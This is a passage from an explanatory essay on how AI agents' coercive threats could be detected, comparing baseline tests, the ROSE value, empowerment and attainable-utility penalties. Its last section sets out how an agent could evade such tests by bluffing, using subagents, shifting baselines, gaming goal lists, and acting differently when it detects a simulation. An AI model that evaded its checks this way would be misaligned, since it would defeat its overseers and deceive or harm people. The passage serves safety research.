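The two baselines agree about four of the cases, including the reward to Carol, but disagree about the polluter and the striker. The polluter would run his factory even if Alice never paid, and the striker would keep working even if she never gave him a raise. Someone who believes that Alice has a right to clean air, and that Bob has a right to stop working, would reverse both results of the non-response test.

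The no-action test gives the answers that this person wants only because, in the table, a factory stands idle and a worker stays at home when nobody acts. A programmer could just as reasonably define "doing nothing" as leaving things running. The baseline would then be −50 for the polluter and 60 for the striker, and the no-action test would give the same answers as the non-response test. The no-action test also fails when someone has a duty to act. Suppose a lifeguard demands 100 before he will rescue Alice. His demand is an offer under the no-action test, because she would drown if he did nothing. It is a threat under the non-response test if he would have rescued her anyway to avoid losing his job.

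The ROSE value doesn't distinguish between the six cases, since it gives each proposer the best payoff he could have had without a payment. In the last case, this assumes Bob's promise to Carol doesn't count as one of his actions.

If an assistant uses the measure to increase Alice's power, the measure should satisfy the button requirement, since otherwise the assistant could raise her score by giving her weapons. But the requirement would be a mistake in a penalty meant to stop an AI from becoming too powerful, because the AI could collect any number of destructive buttons without changing its penalty.

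### What the tests would need to know

To calculate its own empowerment, an agent needs a model of its actions and what it would sense afterwards. For the attainable-utility penalty, it also needs some goals, which can be random. Adding coercion to either measure requires more, starting with a model of Alice and what she cares about.

Random goals might work for some kinds of harm. If Bob threatens to break Alice's leg or burn her house down, he threatens her ability to do most things she could want to do, and five random goals could be enough to detect the threat. They would probably miss a threat to publish her letters, which would hardly affect her ability to do most things. Designers could try to learn her actual goals, but Heitzig and Potham avoid this because goals change and behavior doesn't fully reveal them. Allowing for ordinary human error makes the model even harder to build.

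The tests also need Bob's policy after a refusal. If Alice always pays, we see only that she gives Bob 40 and he then leaves her alone. What he says is evidence of how he would respond to a refusal, but he may be bluffing. Even a one-in-fifty chance of Harm would make refusing worth 1 less than the baseline, so someone has to decide how large a drop matters, as with Nozick's test.

The non-response test also requires Bob's own payoffs, since we have to predict what he would do if pressure never worked. We would have to guess this for a human Bob, but it may be easier if Bob is a computer program, because its developers could run it many times against a simulated Alice who never pays and see whether it still does Harm.

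For the ROSE value, someone has to write down the whole game and decide which conditional plans count as actions.

Even simple versions are hard to compute. Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment from random samples and looked only three steps ahead, on a grid of 25 squares. Modeling a threat to ruin someone's career, which may take years to carry out, could require looking much further ahead.

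Language models can avoid some of these problems because they can recognize many threats from the words alone. For their experiment on surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues gave a model examples labeled as coercive threats or not. "I'll burn my money if you don't do as I say" is a coercive threat, while "I am burning my money in front of you" is not. Applying these labels doesn't require estimating payoffs. But the labels don't always fit the definition of a threat as a conditional proposal. "I will waste $1000 to make sure you suffer" is also labeled coercive, although the speaker demands nothing. Classifying words also doesn't cover silent threats, such as a robber standing in a doorway with a gun.

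### How an agent could avoid detection

An AI that loses reward for making threats has a reason to look for profitable behavior that the test doesn't count. The simplest is bluffing. Suppose Bob would never harm Alice but convinces her that he would. Refusing would actually leave her at 0, so *b* = *n*, and neither baseline test detects a threat even though she pays him 40. Calculating *b* from what she believes would fix this, but that requires modeling her beliefs, which Bob is trying to influence. Heitzig and Potham expect that even a robot built to increase human power might give people false beliefs about one another if the resulting behavior helped those people achieve more.

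Bob could also get someone else to make the threat. Stuart Armstrong described this problem for the attainable-utility penalty in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. In Armstrong's example, a robot has to get to a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the way contain teleporters that could take it anywhere, and the penalty makes the robot keep a constant distance from the nearest one. But it can build a second robot without changing that distance. The second robot then goes straight to a teleporter and uses it to reach the button. The first does nothing forever and incurs no penalty, because the penalty measures only what the first robot could achieve.

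Similarly, Bob could build a machine that Harms people who don't pay him, and then choose Rest whatever Alice does. A test that looked only at his own reply to her refusal would not detect the coercion. The test has to cover everything he causes, including the actions of people he hires. If he hires Carol, the test has to separate what she does because he paid her from what she would have done anyway, which requires a baseline for her too.

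He could also change Alice's baseline before he makes a proposal. If the baseline depends on the present state of the world, he can lock her out and then sell her the key. If it depends on what he would do to someone who never responds, he can build a slightly profitable but very dirty factory and then charge her to close it. Applying the test to his decision to build the factory doesn't help if he would have built it for the profit alone.

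The list of goals is another weak point. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and goal sets, which would make an AI overestimate how much power people have. If "keeps her money" and "stays unharmed" are on Alice's list but "does both" is not, a robbery does not reduce her power on their measure. An AI that helps to choose the list could leave out whatever it plans to take from her.

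Running a program against a simulated Alice has a similar weakness, because the program may detect that she isn't real. A Bob who wanted his demands to pass as offers would then do Harm in the simulation even when she never paid. The developers would conclude that he does Harm for its own sake, and the non-response test would set Alice's baseline at −50.
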